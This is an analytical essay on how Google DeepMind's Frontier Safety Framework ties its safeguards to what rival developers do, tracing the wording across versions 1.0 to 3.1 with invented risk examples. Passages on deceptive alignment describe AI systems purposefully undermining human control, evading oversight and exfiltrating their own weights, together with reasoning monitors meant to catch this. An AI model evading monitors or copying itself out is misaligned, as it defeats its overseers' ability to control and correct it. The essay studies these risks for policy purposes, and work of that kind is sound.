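# Google DeepMind's conditioning of safeguards on industry-wide adoption

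## What Google's safety framework promises, and three ways it refers to other developers

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google sets out how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks, and what protections it will apply when a model becomes capable enough to need them. The framework covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, including the Gemini family. Since February 2025, Google has also stated in the framework that some of these protections will protect society effectively only if all the relevant developers provide something similar. How far that statement loosens Google's own commitments depends on details of wording, which make sense only if one knows how such a framework works.

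### A promise that the company writes for itself

Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published rules for testing their strongest models for severe risks and for applying safeguards when those models reach set levels of capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Companies began publishing frameworks that September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

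These documents began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. But the statute has each developer describe its own approach to thresholds and risks, so a company can be legally required to follow rules, including exceptions, that it mostly chose itself.

Google was the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the latest version. Version 1.0 came out on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and said the risks were beyond the reach of models at the time. If a model triggered the warning tests before the right protections were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such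 as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching dangerous capability levels unprotected (Google DeepMind, 2024). The main text did not make these steps depend on what other developers did.

Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 is the latest listed on Google DeepMind's website, and Rijo (2026) was still reporting its changes on 23 September 2026 in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, so it is very probably the version in force.

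### From first test to release

Suppose Google has trained a new model, M, with unusually strong capabilities in laboratory biology. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets out the process Google would follow before releasing M to the public.

Before the first release outside the company, Google's staff run early-warning evaluations, which test for particular routes to harm, such as a person of modest means trying to produce a biological weapon. The testers give M tools, extra computing time and other aids, because people will build such systems around the model once it is released. The tests measure how close M is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a capability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set its CCLs, Google traces the main paths to a severe harm and then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would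 need to cause it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the CCL when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Other CCLs concern cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

Tests happen at intervals, and a model might pass a CCL between two of them. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. Say that M crosses it. Google now works out how near M really is, with outside experts if it sees a need for them, and draws up a response plan. If M turns out to be a long way off and the risk still looks acceptable, the plan may amount to no more than a new alert threshold. (Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, which call for a lighter form of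 the same treatment.)

M has reached the CCL, so Google now has to consider two sorts of protection. Security mitigations protect M's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft or alteration. Someone who steals the weights can remove any safeguards Google trained into them. Deployment mitigations stop people from doing harm with M while it runs on Google's own services. Google can monitor how customers use M, verify their identities, close accounts, train M to refuse dangerous requests, and patch "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around those refusals.

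Google's testers then attack these safeguards and assess the remaining risk. They may consider how well the safeguards held, how likely misuse is and how harmful it would be, how widely Google plans to offer M, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and what capabilities and safeguards other publicly available models have. Because M has reached a CCL, they must also supply a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level, with steps that reviewers can challenge. For M, they might argue that the model refuses nearly every dangerous request in testing, that skilled testers needed weeks to get around its refusals, and that monitoring caught their attempts within hours. They might add that the low-resourced attackers who would gain most from M are unlikely to do better, and conclude from all this that the added danger is small.

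M goes on general release only if Google's "appropriate governance function" reads the case and finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google may reopen the case later if incidents cast doubt on it. For the misuse CCLs, Google requires deployment mitigations only for external release, so its own staff could be using M well before this point. For the CCLs on AI research, Google also requires mitigations for high-risk internal uses.

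The framework has no numerical definition of "acceptable". Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and it says it aims for a proportionate balance between safety and innovation. The newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement but complained that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A provision about other companies' models therefore informs a decision that Google makes by itself, using a flexible standard.

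### How strong is strong enough? The RAND levels

Google uses a scale from RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, to describe how well it should guard a model's weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways to gain access to weights, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources and skill behind them. Each security level (SL) is the protection a developer needs against the matching class, and each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

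| Level | Attacker that the protection should withstand | Where Google recommends it in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | Weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs, in a reinforced form, "2+" |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Models that substantially accelerate AI research |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | Models that can fully automate AI research |
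| SL5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority | Nowhere |

The "2+" is Google's own addition, which supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google also adopts only the goals of each RAND level, not RAND's list of concrete measures for it, so the company decides what meeting a level involves.

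The upper levels are expensive and also restrict how a developer works. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same scale to protecting research ideas. They concluded that levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how an organisation operates, with restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and that some of the measures might be impossible without government help. Weights are easier to protect than ideas, so securing them should impose a lighter burden of the same kind. A developer that takes on this burden alone slows its own research while its competitors carry on as before. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and noted that none of this is public.

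RAND also notes that guarding a particular copy of a model has no value once the developer has released the model's weights to the public. Nobody disputes this, since it concerns copies of the same model. The claim that guarding one model loses its value when a different, equally capable model is unguarded goes further, and it requires an idea of how much one model adds to the danger that already exists.

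### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total: how likely the harm is, all causes together. Marginal risk is the part that one model adds to a stated baseline, or

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline.

In an invented example, the yearly chance of a severe biological attack is 1 in 1,000 in a world without generative AI. A rival company has already released a capable model with hardly any safeguards, raising the chance to 5 in 1,000. Google is now considering releasing M, which is just as capable and has equally thin safeguards. Most of the people who would misuse M can already misuse the rival's model, so the release would raise the chance only to 5.2 in 1,000, which is the absolute risk. The marginal risk of M, measured from the day before its release, is 0.2 in 1,000.

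Marginal risk depends on the baseline. If M had been the only such model, it would have raised the chance from 1 to about 5 in 1,000, a marginal risk of 4 in 1,000, even though the model itself would be the same. M's marginal risk would also rise if the rival later repaired its safeguards, because M would then be the attacker's best option and account for most of the danger. A low marginal risk therefore depends partly on other developers' models and lasts only as long as those models stay as they are.

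Version 3.1 includes both baselines. To decide whether a model has reached a misuse CCL, Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do and how well their makers have protected them. M can therefore count as dangerous at the first stage (4 in 1,000) and as adding almost nothing at the second (0.2 in 1,000) without contradiction.

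### Claim, condition and rule

Google's texts bring in other developers in three distinct ways, and it is easy to run them together.

The effectiveness claim is that certain safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers apply them. Whether this is true doesn't depend on what Google does, and the claim has appeared in every version of the framework since 2.0.

Under the adoption condition, Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The condition concerns Google's own conduct and applies to the framework as a whole. It appears only in version 2.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

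A comparison rule lets a developer accept weaker safeguards because comparable models from other developers are no better protected. The developer applies the rule within a framework it has already adopted, one model at a time, when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Google included such a rule in its criteria for that decision in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and kept it in version 3.1.

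None of the three implies either of the others. An imaginary developer could assert any one of them and reject the remaining two without contradicting itself:

- Effectiveness claim only: "Our defences against theft will protect the public only if every laboratory has them, but we will build them whatever the others do, and we will not relax them because a rival's model is poorly guarded."
- Adoption condition only: "These safeguards would do good even if we alone used them, and once we adopt them we will make no exceptions for what rivals have released, but we may not adopt them unless our competitors do."
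- Comparison rule only: "Our safeguards do good on their own and we will follow this framework whatever others decide, but where an equally capable model is on the market with lighter safeguards, we may match those."

The first developer takes on the burden of safeguards that it believes may do the public very little good. The second wants other developers to join it before it starts. The third has started but reserves the right to do less for a particular model. In practice, the effectiveness claim often serves as an argument for the other two, since a developer that believes its safeguards achieve little alone has less reason to apply them alone. But the argument needs further premises, because "Only if all apply them will society be well protected" is compatible with one developer's safeguards doing some good, perhaps enough to be worth the burden.

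## The February 2025 text: Google's adoption "may depend" on others

Google first stated the effectiveness claim and the adoption condition in version 2.0 of its framework, in the same sentence. Neither appeared in the framework it had published less than nine months earlier.

### Other developers in version 1.0

In version 1.0, Google referred to the rest of the industry only to describe particular safeguards. Level 0, the lowest of its five security levels, means "industry standard" controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Level 1 of its four deployment levels means using, where appropriate, the "prevailing industry safeguards" against the capability in question. Safeguards defined this way will change to some extent as competitors' safeguards do, but Google did not make its use of any safeguard depend on whether others used it. In the launch post, Dragan and colleagues hoped that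 publishing the approach would help Google and others agree on standards, but they set no condition either. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, likewise found no reference in version 1.0 to risk relative to competitors' models, and dated the idea to version 2.0.

Version 1.0 was hardly a firm promise, though. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, objected that it contained no commitments and that Google often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". Google had also left matching security levels to CCLs for future work. As long as no capability required expensive security, there was little for a condition on other companies' adoption to limit.

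Version 2.0 added the condition, along with much of the missing detail. Google now recommended a RAND security level for each misuse CCL and named the internal councils that would approve response plans. It also required a safety case before general release for each misuse CCL, whereas version 1.0 had required one only for deployment level 2. Other changes loosened the framework. Under version 1.0, Google "would" pause or take an equivalent step, but under version 2.0 a response plan "may" involve a pause. Google also replaced its aim of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power) with testing them "regularly."

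### The passages on other developers

These are the places in version 2.0 where Google refers to other developers or their models:

| Place | What Google writes | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: effectiveness claim | Adoption "would only result in effective risk mitigation for society" if all relevant organisations provide similar protection | "Certain mitigations", which Google does not list |
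| Preamble: adoption condition | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | "The protocols described in this Framework" |
| Security: adjustment | Google may adjust the levels if, for example, a model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks | Recommended security levels for misuse CCLs |
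| Security: usefulness | The recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them | The same levels |
| Security: models that can fully automate AI research | SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole" | Security at a single CCL |
| Deceptive alignment | Effective mitigation "requires the application of safeguards to all AI systems reaching critical capabilities" | Safeguards against AI systems that purposefully undermine human control |

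In the preamble, Google calls the safety of frontier AI "a global public good", which in economics means a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. It describes its protocols as a "recommended approach" and asks readers to treat the mitigations that depend on wide use as recommendations for the industry collectively. If a company publishes a plan for its own models, outsiders can check whether it kept to the plan, but a recommendation to a whole industry does not commit any particular company, including the one that makes it.

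Google makes two different claims about how much good one developer's safeguards do alone. It first writes that their social value is "significantly reduced" without broad use, which leaves some value. In the next sentence, it writes that they reduce society's risk effectively only if all the relevant organisations take part. It makes both claims about security, writing that the recommendations "will only be effective" if the entire field applies them and that their usefulness is otherwise limited. Google never chose between the two claims, and only the stricter one comes close to being a reason not to start alone.

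The adjustment clause is the closest that version 2.0 comes to a comparison rule, but it concerns whether comparable models have done harm, not how well their makers protect them. If a rival's model had been on sale for a year and nobody had traced a disaster to it, Google could take this as evidence that the capability is less dangerous than it had feared, and lower the recommended security level. That evidence would be weaker than it looks because the rival's own safeguards may have prevented the harm, and the clause does not address them. Williams and colleagues cite the adoption condition as the place where Google introduced the idea of risk relative to competitors. The adjustment clause seems to fit that description better, since it compares one model with another, while the condition concerns whether Google follows its protocols at all.

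### Level 4 security, for everyone

For most CCLs, Google's reasons for its recommended security levels don't involve competitors. It recommends SL2 for weapons because the low-resourced actors whom such a model would help are unlikely to be able to steal it. It also recommends SL2 for cyber attacks, because defences may improve as the models do, which makes the net harm of a theft unclear and weighs against more expensive protection. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for instance to twice its 2020–2024 pace.

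Google mentions other developers in the recommendation itself only for models that can fully automate AI research at a cost competitive with human researchers. It argues that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the other CCLs, and that the result could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence. It therefore recommends SL4 despite "substantial innovation costs", but emphasises that the whole field must take this on.

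Here, "must" applies to the field. Google might have meant that it would secure its own model to SL4 and that others ought to do the same, or that SL4 was too expensive for it to take on alone. The "but" makes the second reading somewhat more likely. Either way, Google tied the safeguard most explicitly to what others do for the capability it considered the most dangerous in its misuse table. The question may rarely come up at the lower levels, since Google notes that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended baseline.

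*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a critical review of version 1.0 from June 2024, had already made a similar argument about securing a model like Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest. The reviewer favored level 3 security on Google's old scale, which Google equated roughly with RAND's level 4, if every laboratory could be persuaded to adopt it. He saw "no real point" in it if laboratories with similar models stayed at level 0. For models with more dangerous capabilities, he asked for level 4 security without making it conditional on what other laboratories did. One can therefore accept the argument for an ordinary model and still want a developer to protect a dangerous one whatever its competitors do, but Google applied its caveat to dangerous models.

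### Deceptive alignment

Version 2.0 was also the first to address deceptive alignment, which Google defines as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. A model reaches the first CCL when it reasons well enough to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight, to the point that Google could no longer rule out a serious loss of control. As a safeguard, Google proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second CCL the monitor is no longer enough, and Google lists only research for that stage.

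Google states, without a "may", that effective mitigation "requires" safeguards on all such systems. That claim is about addressing the risk as a whole, and it leaves open what Google will do if other systems lack safeguards. Monitoring Google's own model would still reduce the danger from that model. Google presents the section as "one possible approach" for an industry that needs to adopt some strategy.

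### How far the condition reaches

None of these passages singles out deployment mitigations, which Google describes in some of its firmest language. The process "will be applied" to models that reach a CCL, and general release happens "only after" the appropriate corporate body finds the safety case adequate. But the adoption condition covers "the protocols described in this Framework", and the document's first sentence defines the framework as "a set of protocols". Read literally, the condition applies to early-warning tests, alert thresholds, response plans, safety cases and information sharing with governments, as well as security.

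Google's reason does not apply to early-warning tests or safety cases. An early-warning test is just as informative about Google's own model if no other company runs such tests. A safety case for a Gemini model helps Google's councils decide about that model even if no other company writes one.

The sentence could also be read more narrowly, since it begins with "these mitigations", meaning the ones that need wide use, and "protocols" may be a loose synonym for them. But the sentence uses both nouns, and a few lines earlier the text refers to protocols for detecting capability levels, which are not mitigations. The broad reading therefore fits the wording better, even if the narrow one fits the argument.

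The phrase "may depend" leaves Google free to adopt the protocols or not, whatever other companies do. Google could follow every protocol while its rivals followed none, abandon a protocol because they had not matched it, or hold back even after all of them had joined, and each course would be consistent with the sentence. Google neither promised to adopt the protocols if others did nor said it would adopt them only if others did. The wording makes clear only that Google has not promised to adopt them regardless of what others do.

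### Undefined terms

Google does not define "relevant organizations". Elsewhere in the document, it refers to the group as "the industry", "the entire frontier AI field" or "the frontier AI field as a whole". The preamble refers to AI systems "reaching critical capabilities", so the term may cover only the developers of such systems, which would make the group small, but Google does not say so. It also does not say whether the term includes companies that publish their models' weights. Published weights cannot be protected from theft, so such a company could never provide similar security. If it counts as relevant, the condition fails for as long as it keeps publishing them.

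The word "similar" raises a different problem, because Google applies it to two things. The effectiveness claim refers to similar *levels of protection*, while the adoption condition refers to similar *protocols*. Suppose one rival publishes a framework almost identical to Google's but neglects its security, while another publishes nothing but guards its models better than Google does. Under the adoption condition, the first company counts in favour of Google's adoption and the second probably does not. Under the effectiveness claim, the reverse is true. Protocols are much easier to check than levels of protection, which may be why Google chose the word, but the argument for the condition rests on protection.

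Google also does not say who would decide whether others had done enough. Three internal councils may help approve response plans, and one of them, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework, but Google asks none of them to assess other companies. Such an assessment would be hard. Williams and colleagues point out that developers may keep safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, that a model's behaviour may not reveal all the measures behind it, and that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own safeguards. They were writing about comparing risk between models, but a company trying to judge whether its rivals offered similar protection would face the same obstacles.

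Google also did not say what it would do if the others fell short. It might have adopted a lower security level, kept the tests and dropped the rest, or postponed the decision. The document sets no minimum safeguards that Google would keep regardless, no date for a decision and no duty to announce one. Under the section on disclosure, Google "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That could have covered some cases in which Google had withheld a safeguard because of its rivals, but only once the danger was already serious.

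### The launch post

Google DeepMind gave its own explanation in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied version 2.0 on 4 February. The post calls security a collective-action problem, meaning that all would gain if all acted but each has reason not to act alone. It says the value to society of any single developer's security falls significantly if the rest of the field does not follow. It adds that because building such security will take time, all frontier developers should work together on it and speed up the move to common standards.

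The post makes this argument only in its section on security. The part on deployment describes safety cases and corporate review without mentioning what competitors do, and the part on deceptive alignment encourages further research. The post gives the reason for the adoption condition, which is that security works poorly when one company improves it alone, but it leaves out the condition and concludes that everyone should improve security together. The framework adds that Google may not go ahead by itself, and it applies this to every protocol.

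The post also makes the meaning of "adoption" less clear. In it, Google DeepMind reports that it had already implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating frontier models such as Gemini 2.0. Google had therefore adopted at least the testing without waiting for the field to agree, so the condition could apply only to the more burdensome steps still to come or to its continued use of protocols already in place. The post makes it plausible that Google was thinking mainly of burdensome security measures, but Google never wrote that limit into the framework.

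### First reactions

Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) appeared that morning, a week before an international AI summit in Paris. Its opening paragraphs covered the new techniques against deceptive models rather than the condition.

People who followed safety frameworks closely disagreed about the sentence in online discussion that February. One critic compared it with Meta's first framework, published the same week, in which Meta limited its protection against theft to what was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". He asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfilled the promises the companies had made at Seoul. Another commentator thought Google's security levels were too low but was glad the company had said that everyone needed to act. He likened the problem to a stag hunt, the standard example of an assurance game, in which each party prefers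 to cooperate only if the others do.

These two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different halves of the sentence. The commentator who welcomed the passage praised the effectiveness claim and the accompanying appeal to the industry. The critic objected that Google used the claim to make its own conduct uncertain. Google had made the same claim in its launch post without adding that uncertainty.

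The sentence stayed in the document for about seven and a half months. During that time, Google recorded one correction to the document, which fixed a faulty web link. Google then left the condition out of version 3.0 in September 2025.

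## The September 2025 and April 2026 texts: the condition goes, a comparison with rivals' models comes in

In version 3.0 of the framework, Google deleted the adoption condition. It kept the effectiveness claim and added rules under which it considers how well other companies' models are protected when deciding whether one of its own is safe enough. Version 3.1 kept this arrangement with a few wording changes.

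### What changed, passage by passage

| Passage | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness claim | Effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection | Same claim | Same claim |
| Description of the safeguards that need wide use | "recommendations for the industry collectively" | "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" | As in 3.0 |
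| Adoption condition | Google's adoption "may depend" on others | Absent | Absent |
| Comparable models as a ground for lowering a recommended security level | They "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks" | They "have weaker security applied" | As in 3.0 |
| Rivals' models in the judgement of safeguards against misuse | Absent | One listed consideration | As in 3.0, and also for the lower Tracked Capability Level on weapons |
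| Rivals' models in the judgement of whether security is adequate | Absent | Security may be adequate if it matches or exceeds theirs | As in 3.0, and also for both Tracked Capability Levels |
| Words that introduce the criteria for accepting a risk | No such list | "if, for example" | "if" |
| Deceptive alignment | Effective mitigation "requires" safeguards on all systems with critical capabilities | Absent | Absent |

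Google kept two passages about the rest of the industry in both revisions. It writes that its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them, and that the field as a whole must adopt SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

Google removed the adoption condition, which had been the second half of a sentence in the preamble, and rewrote the rest of the sentence. The new opening, "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", is milder than the old one, because a safeguard that works best under universal adoption presumably does some good without it. But the same sentence then repeats the old claim that Google's adoption would be effective for society "only if" all the others provide similar protection. Google had made both claims in version 2.0, in neighbouring sentences.

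Google also stopped presenting the framework as advice, except on security. In version 2.0, Google called the protocols its "recommended approach" and said it might change its "approach and recommendations" over time. In version 3.0, it calls them simply its "approach". It still calls the security levels recommendations and defines them as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply".

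### How rivals' models count towards an acceptable risk

Version 2.0 had no list of conditions for accepting a risk, but in version 3.0 Google added a summary of its criteria. For a model that has reached a misuse CCL, the summary contains one test for deployment safeguards and one for security. Google does not join them with "and", but the tests address different routes to harm, so the natural reading is that a model must pass both.

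To pass the deployment test in version 3.1, Google's safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google includes the capabilities and safeguards of other public models in a non-exhaustive list of considerations. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google does not say how much weight each consideration carries, so a rival model with few safeguards counts in favour of release but is not decisive.

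Google gives a stricter version of the same comparison in its section on developing and assessing deployment safeguards. In that example, another company's public model has reached the same capability level, and its safeguards prevent misuse less effectively than those on Google's model. This makes sense as a claim about attackers, who will choose the easier of two equally useful models. In the summary, the rival's model only needs to have "few mitigations", and Google does not say that its own model must have more. A Google model with safeguards as weak as its rival's would fit the summary's example but not the stricter one, and Google does not say which one applies.

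The comparison can also enter through the standard that Google's reviewers apply at the end. Version 3.0 required them to find that Google had reduced "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" to an acceptable level. Version 3.1 specifies that this is the increase "from the proposed external deployment". A rival's model already on sale is part of the baseline for that increase, so a reviewer could apply the same discount without mentioning competitors.

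### Security that matches the others

For security, the comparison can be sufficient by itself. A model passes if its protection reaches the recommended level. It also passes if Google "otherwise" assesses the protection as adequate, for instance because it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". (Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, in which case protection against theft no longer matters.)

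Google does not say which of the other models it will use as the standard. If five laboratories guard comparable models at five different levels, matching the weakest would satisfy the wording as well as matching the strongest. The other models do not have to be public either, although Google would struggle to learn how well a competitor guards an unreleased one. Google can be most certain about the security of a model whose weights anyone can download, because those weights are unprotected, but a comparison with such a model would also justify the least protection.

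Such a rule also creates a problem when several developers use it, because each can cite the others and nothing ties their common standard to the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could enable a collective weakening of standards.

### Models that speed up AI research

Google left competitors' deployment safeguards off the list for the CCLs on AI research. That list covers how effective Google's own safeguards are, how the model tends to behave, and how severe related events have been. Google explains in a footnote that deployment could lead to severe harm in different ways for the two kinds of CCL.

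A criminal who wants help with an attack can use whichever public model is easiest to misuse, so a rival model with weaker safeguards draws him away from Google's. This does not happen when Google's own staff use a model to speed up research, or when a model evades their oversight. In those cases, a badly supervised model at another company adds to the overall danger without making Google's model any safer. The omission does not rule these cases out, however, because this list also begins with "such as".

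The security comparison still applies to these CCLs, even for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams of AI researchers. It makes some sense for theft, since a thief choosing among equally capable models will probably go for the worst guarded. But Google writes in the same part of the framework that security also protects against "the model exfiltrating itself", or copying its own weights out of Google's systems, and lax security at another laboratory does nothing to prevent that.

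In version 3.1, Google extended the security comparison to its new Tracked Capability Levels. It recommends no RAND level for these, so a model passes if Google judges its security adequate, and one of the grounds Google names is that the security matches that of comparable models. One of the new levels covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. The comparison is poorly suited to that danger for the same reason.

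### Two small edits

The adjustment clause in version 2.0 let Google lower a recommended security level if comparable models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0 on, those models need only be publicly available and "have weaker security applied". Google explains in brackets that the marginal benefit of higher security is then limited. It has also dropped the word "empirical" from its statement that it might adjust the levels if its "empirical understanding of the risks" changed.

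Suppose criminals steal a rival's poorly guarded model and use it to black out a large city. Under version 2.0, Google could not have cited that model as a reason for lower security, because it had demonstrably contributed to severe harm. Under the later wording, Google can cite it, and the theft is good evidence that the rival's security was weak. The later versions no longer list a harmless record as a ground for lower security, but the passage still says "for example", so Google could probably rely on such a record anyway.

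The edit was therefore not a simple loosening, but it did change what the safeguards depend on, from how dangerous a capability has turned out to be to how carelessly other companies guard it. When a capability is extremely dangerous and other companies guard it badly, the later wording supports less protection, where the earlier wording might have supported more.

In version 3.1, Google also removed the words "for example" from the start of the criteria. Under version 3.0, Google would deem a risk acceptable "if, for example," the model passed the tests for deployment and security. Read literally, the tests were only illustrations, and Google could have accepted a model on grounds it had never written down. The tests now read as the actual conditions.

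Version 3.1 makes the framework firmer and moves the comparison with rivals' models into the stated test, where version 3.0 had it only as an example within an example. The tests keep much of their flexibility, through "such as" in the deployment test and "e.g." and "otherwise assess" in the security test. Google also added a phrase to the security test that lets the company find protection adequate "based on mitigations already in place".

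Version 3.1 also changes the example of effective safeguards, in a way that points towards stricter ones. The example in version 3.0 was tests suggesting that the risk was "substantially lower" than it would be without safeguards, which almost any working safeguard could achieve. The new example is that attackers "are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards", which is harder to achieve and does not depend on anyone else's model.

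### One model at the cyber threshold, with and without a weak rival

A hypothetical model, N, shows how much the comparison can matter. N has reached Google's CCL for cyber attacks, meaning it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Such a case is no longer remote, since Google could not rule out that its new Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching this CCL, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

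Suppose 100 criminal groups would use a model like N for a severe attack if they could, and 20 of them can get past its safeguards. Google guards N's weights at SL2 rather than the recommended "2+". Suppose also that Google's reviewers would accept a public release that gave the capability to at most five more groups. The framework contains no such number, but the reviewers must set some limit.

N counts as having reached the CCL whatever rivals have released, so it needs a safety case and internal approval before public release.

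**With a weakly protected rival.** Another company already sells R, a model as capable as N, with safeguards that 90 of the 100 groups can defeat. Of the 20 groups that could misuse N, 18 can already misuse R. Releasing N therefore gives the capability to only two more groups, so the reviewers can approve it with its present safeguards. R's maker also protects R's weights at a level below SL2. Google can find N's security adequate because it is stronger than R's, or lower the recommended level because a comparable public model has weaker security, and in either case it can sell N unchanged.

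If no rival has a comparable model, all 20 groups would gain the capability from N, so the reviewers turn the release down. Google must then improve the safeguards until at most five groups can defeat them, or offer N to fewer customers, because it also considers the scope of a release. With no rival's security to match, Google must also raise N's security to "2+" or find another reason to call SL2 adequate. Keeping N in-house would not avoid this, because the security test also applies to further development.

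N and its safeguards are identical in the two cases. With R present, Google does not have to reduce the number of successful groups from 20 to five or raise its security from SL2 to "2+". If R's maker had neglected safeguards against misuse but guarded the weights well, Google would have avoided only the reduction in successful groups. If several rivals had already released well-protected models, the comparison would have changed little about what Google had to do, since few of the 20 groups would have had an alternative to N.

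If R's maker withdrew it, the 18 groups that had relied on R could turn to N, so the saving might not last. Google writes that its process will allow it to detect "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment", but says only that it "may" update an assessment after release based on monitoring, including information about incidents. It does not commit to reassessing N if a competitor improves or withdraws a model, even where the competitor's weakness was the reason for approving N.

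### What Google said about the rewrite

Google did not explain the deletion in either version of the framework or in the launch post for version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The post describes a new CCL on harmful manipulation, a changed approach to misaligned models and a sharper process for assessing risk. It mentions "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" but not that these may take other companies' models into account. It gives general reasons for the update: work with outside experts, lessons from applying the earlier versions, and evolving best practice.

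The post also omits the collective-action argument that Google DeepMind made when it launched version 2.0. Flynn and colleagues promise to keep collaborating across industry, academia and government, but they do not say that the value of Google's safeguards depends on what that collaboration achieves.

Version 3.0 lists earlier versions but does not say what changed. Version 3.1 has a change log with six entries, none of which mentions the comparison rules or the removal of "for example", unless Google meant "more detail on our risk management process" to cover them. The newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* goes through the new version's changes one by one but does not mention these edits either.

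### Retreat or relocation

With the condition deleted, nothing in version 3.0 or 3.1 suggests that Google might decline to adopt the framework because others have not adopted theirs. Read literally, version 2.0 also made the early-warning tests and safety cases conditional, and the later versions do not. Google extended some of these duties in version 3.0. That version requires a safety case before external deployments in general, where version 2.0 required one only before general availability. For the CCLs on AI research, it also requires one before large-scale internal use. In version 3.1, Google raised the recommended security for three misuse CCLs without waiting for an industry agreement.

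The comparison rules also require more of Google than the condition did. To use them, Google needs a comparable model from a rival and some evidence of how well the rival protects it. For deployment at a CCL, Google must also put the argument in a safety case that internal reviewers can challenge. The condition required no evidence, and Google could have invoked it for every model at once.

Google may also have had a legal motive for removing the condition. A company that must comply with its own published framework has an obvious reason to remove a sentence suggesting that it might not adopt that framework. The newsletter's reviewer reads version 3.1 partly as a description of how Google meets its regulatory obligations. But this motive is a guess, and even if it is correct, it wouldn't show that Google had changed its mind about acting alone.

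On the other reading, Google moved its dependence on competitors from the preamble into its decision rules. It deleted the condition and introduced the comparison rules in the same revision, and it kept the effectiveness claim, which supports both the condition and the rules. The security comparison addresses what seems to have been Google's main concern in February 2025, the burden of maintaining strong security when others don't. Google can no longer skip cheap tests, which it had little reason to do anyway, but it still has a way to avoid expensive safeguards.

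Google's reliance on what other developers do has grown in one respect, because since version 3.0 a rival's poor safeguards can also count in favour of releasing a dangerous model to the public. It also takes fewer developers to justify holding back safeguards. The adoption condition referred to organisations "across the field", so Google would have had a poor excuse if nine out of ten developers had adopted similar protocols. Under the comparison rules, the tenth developer's model may be enough to justify it.

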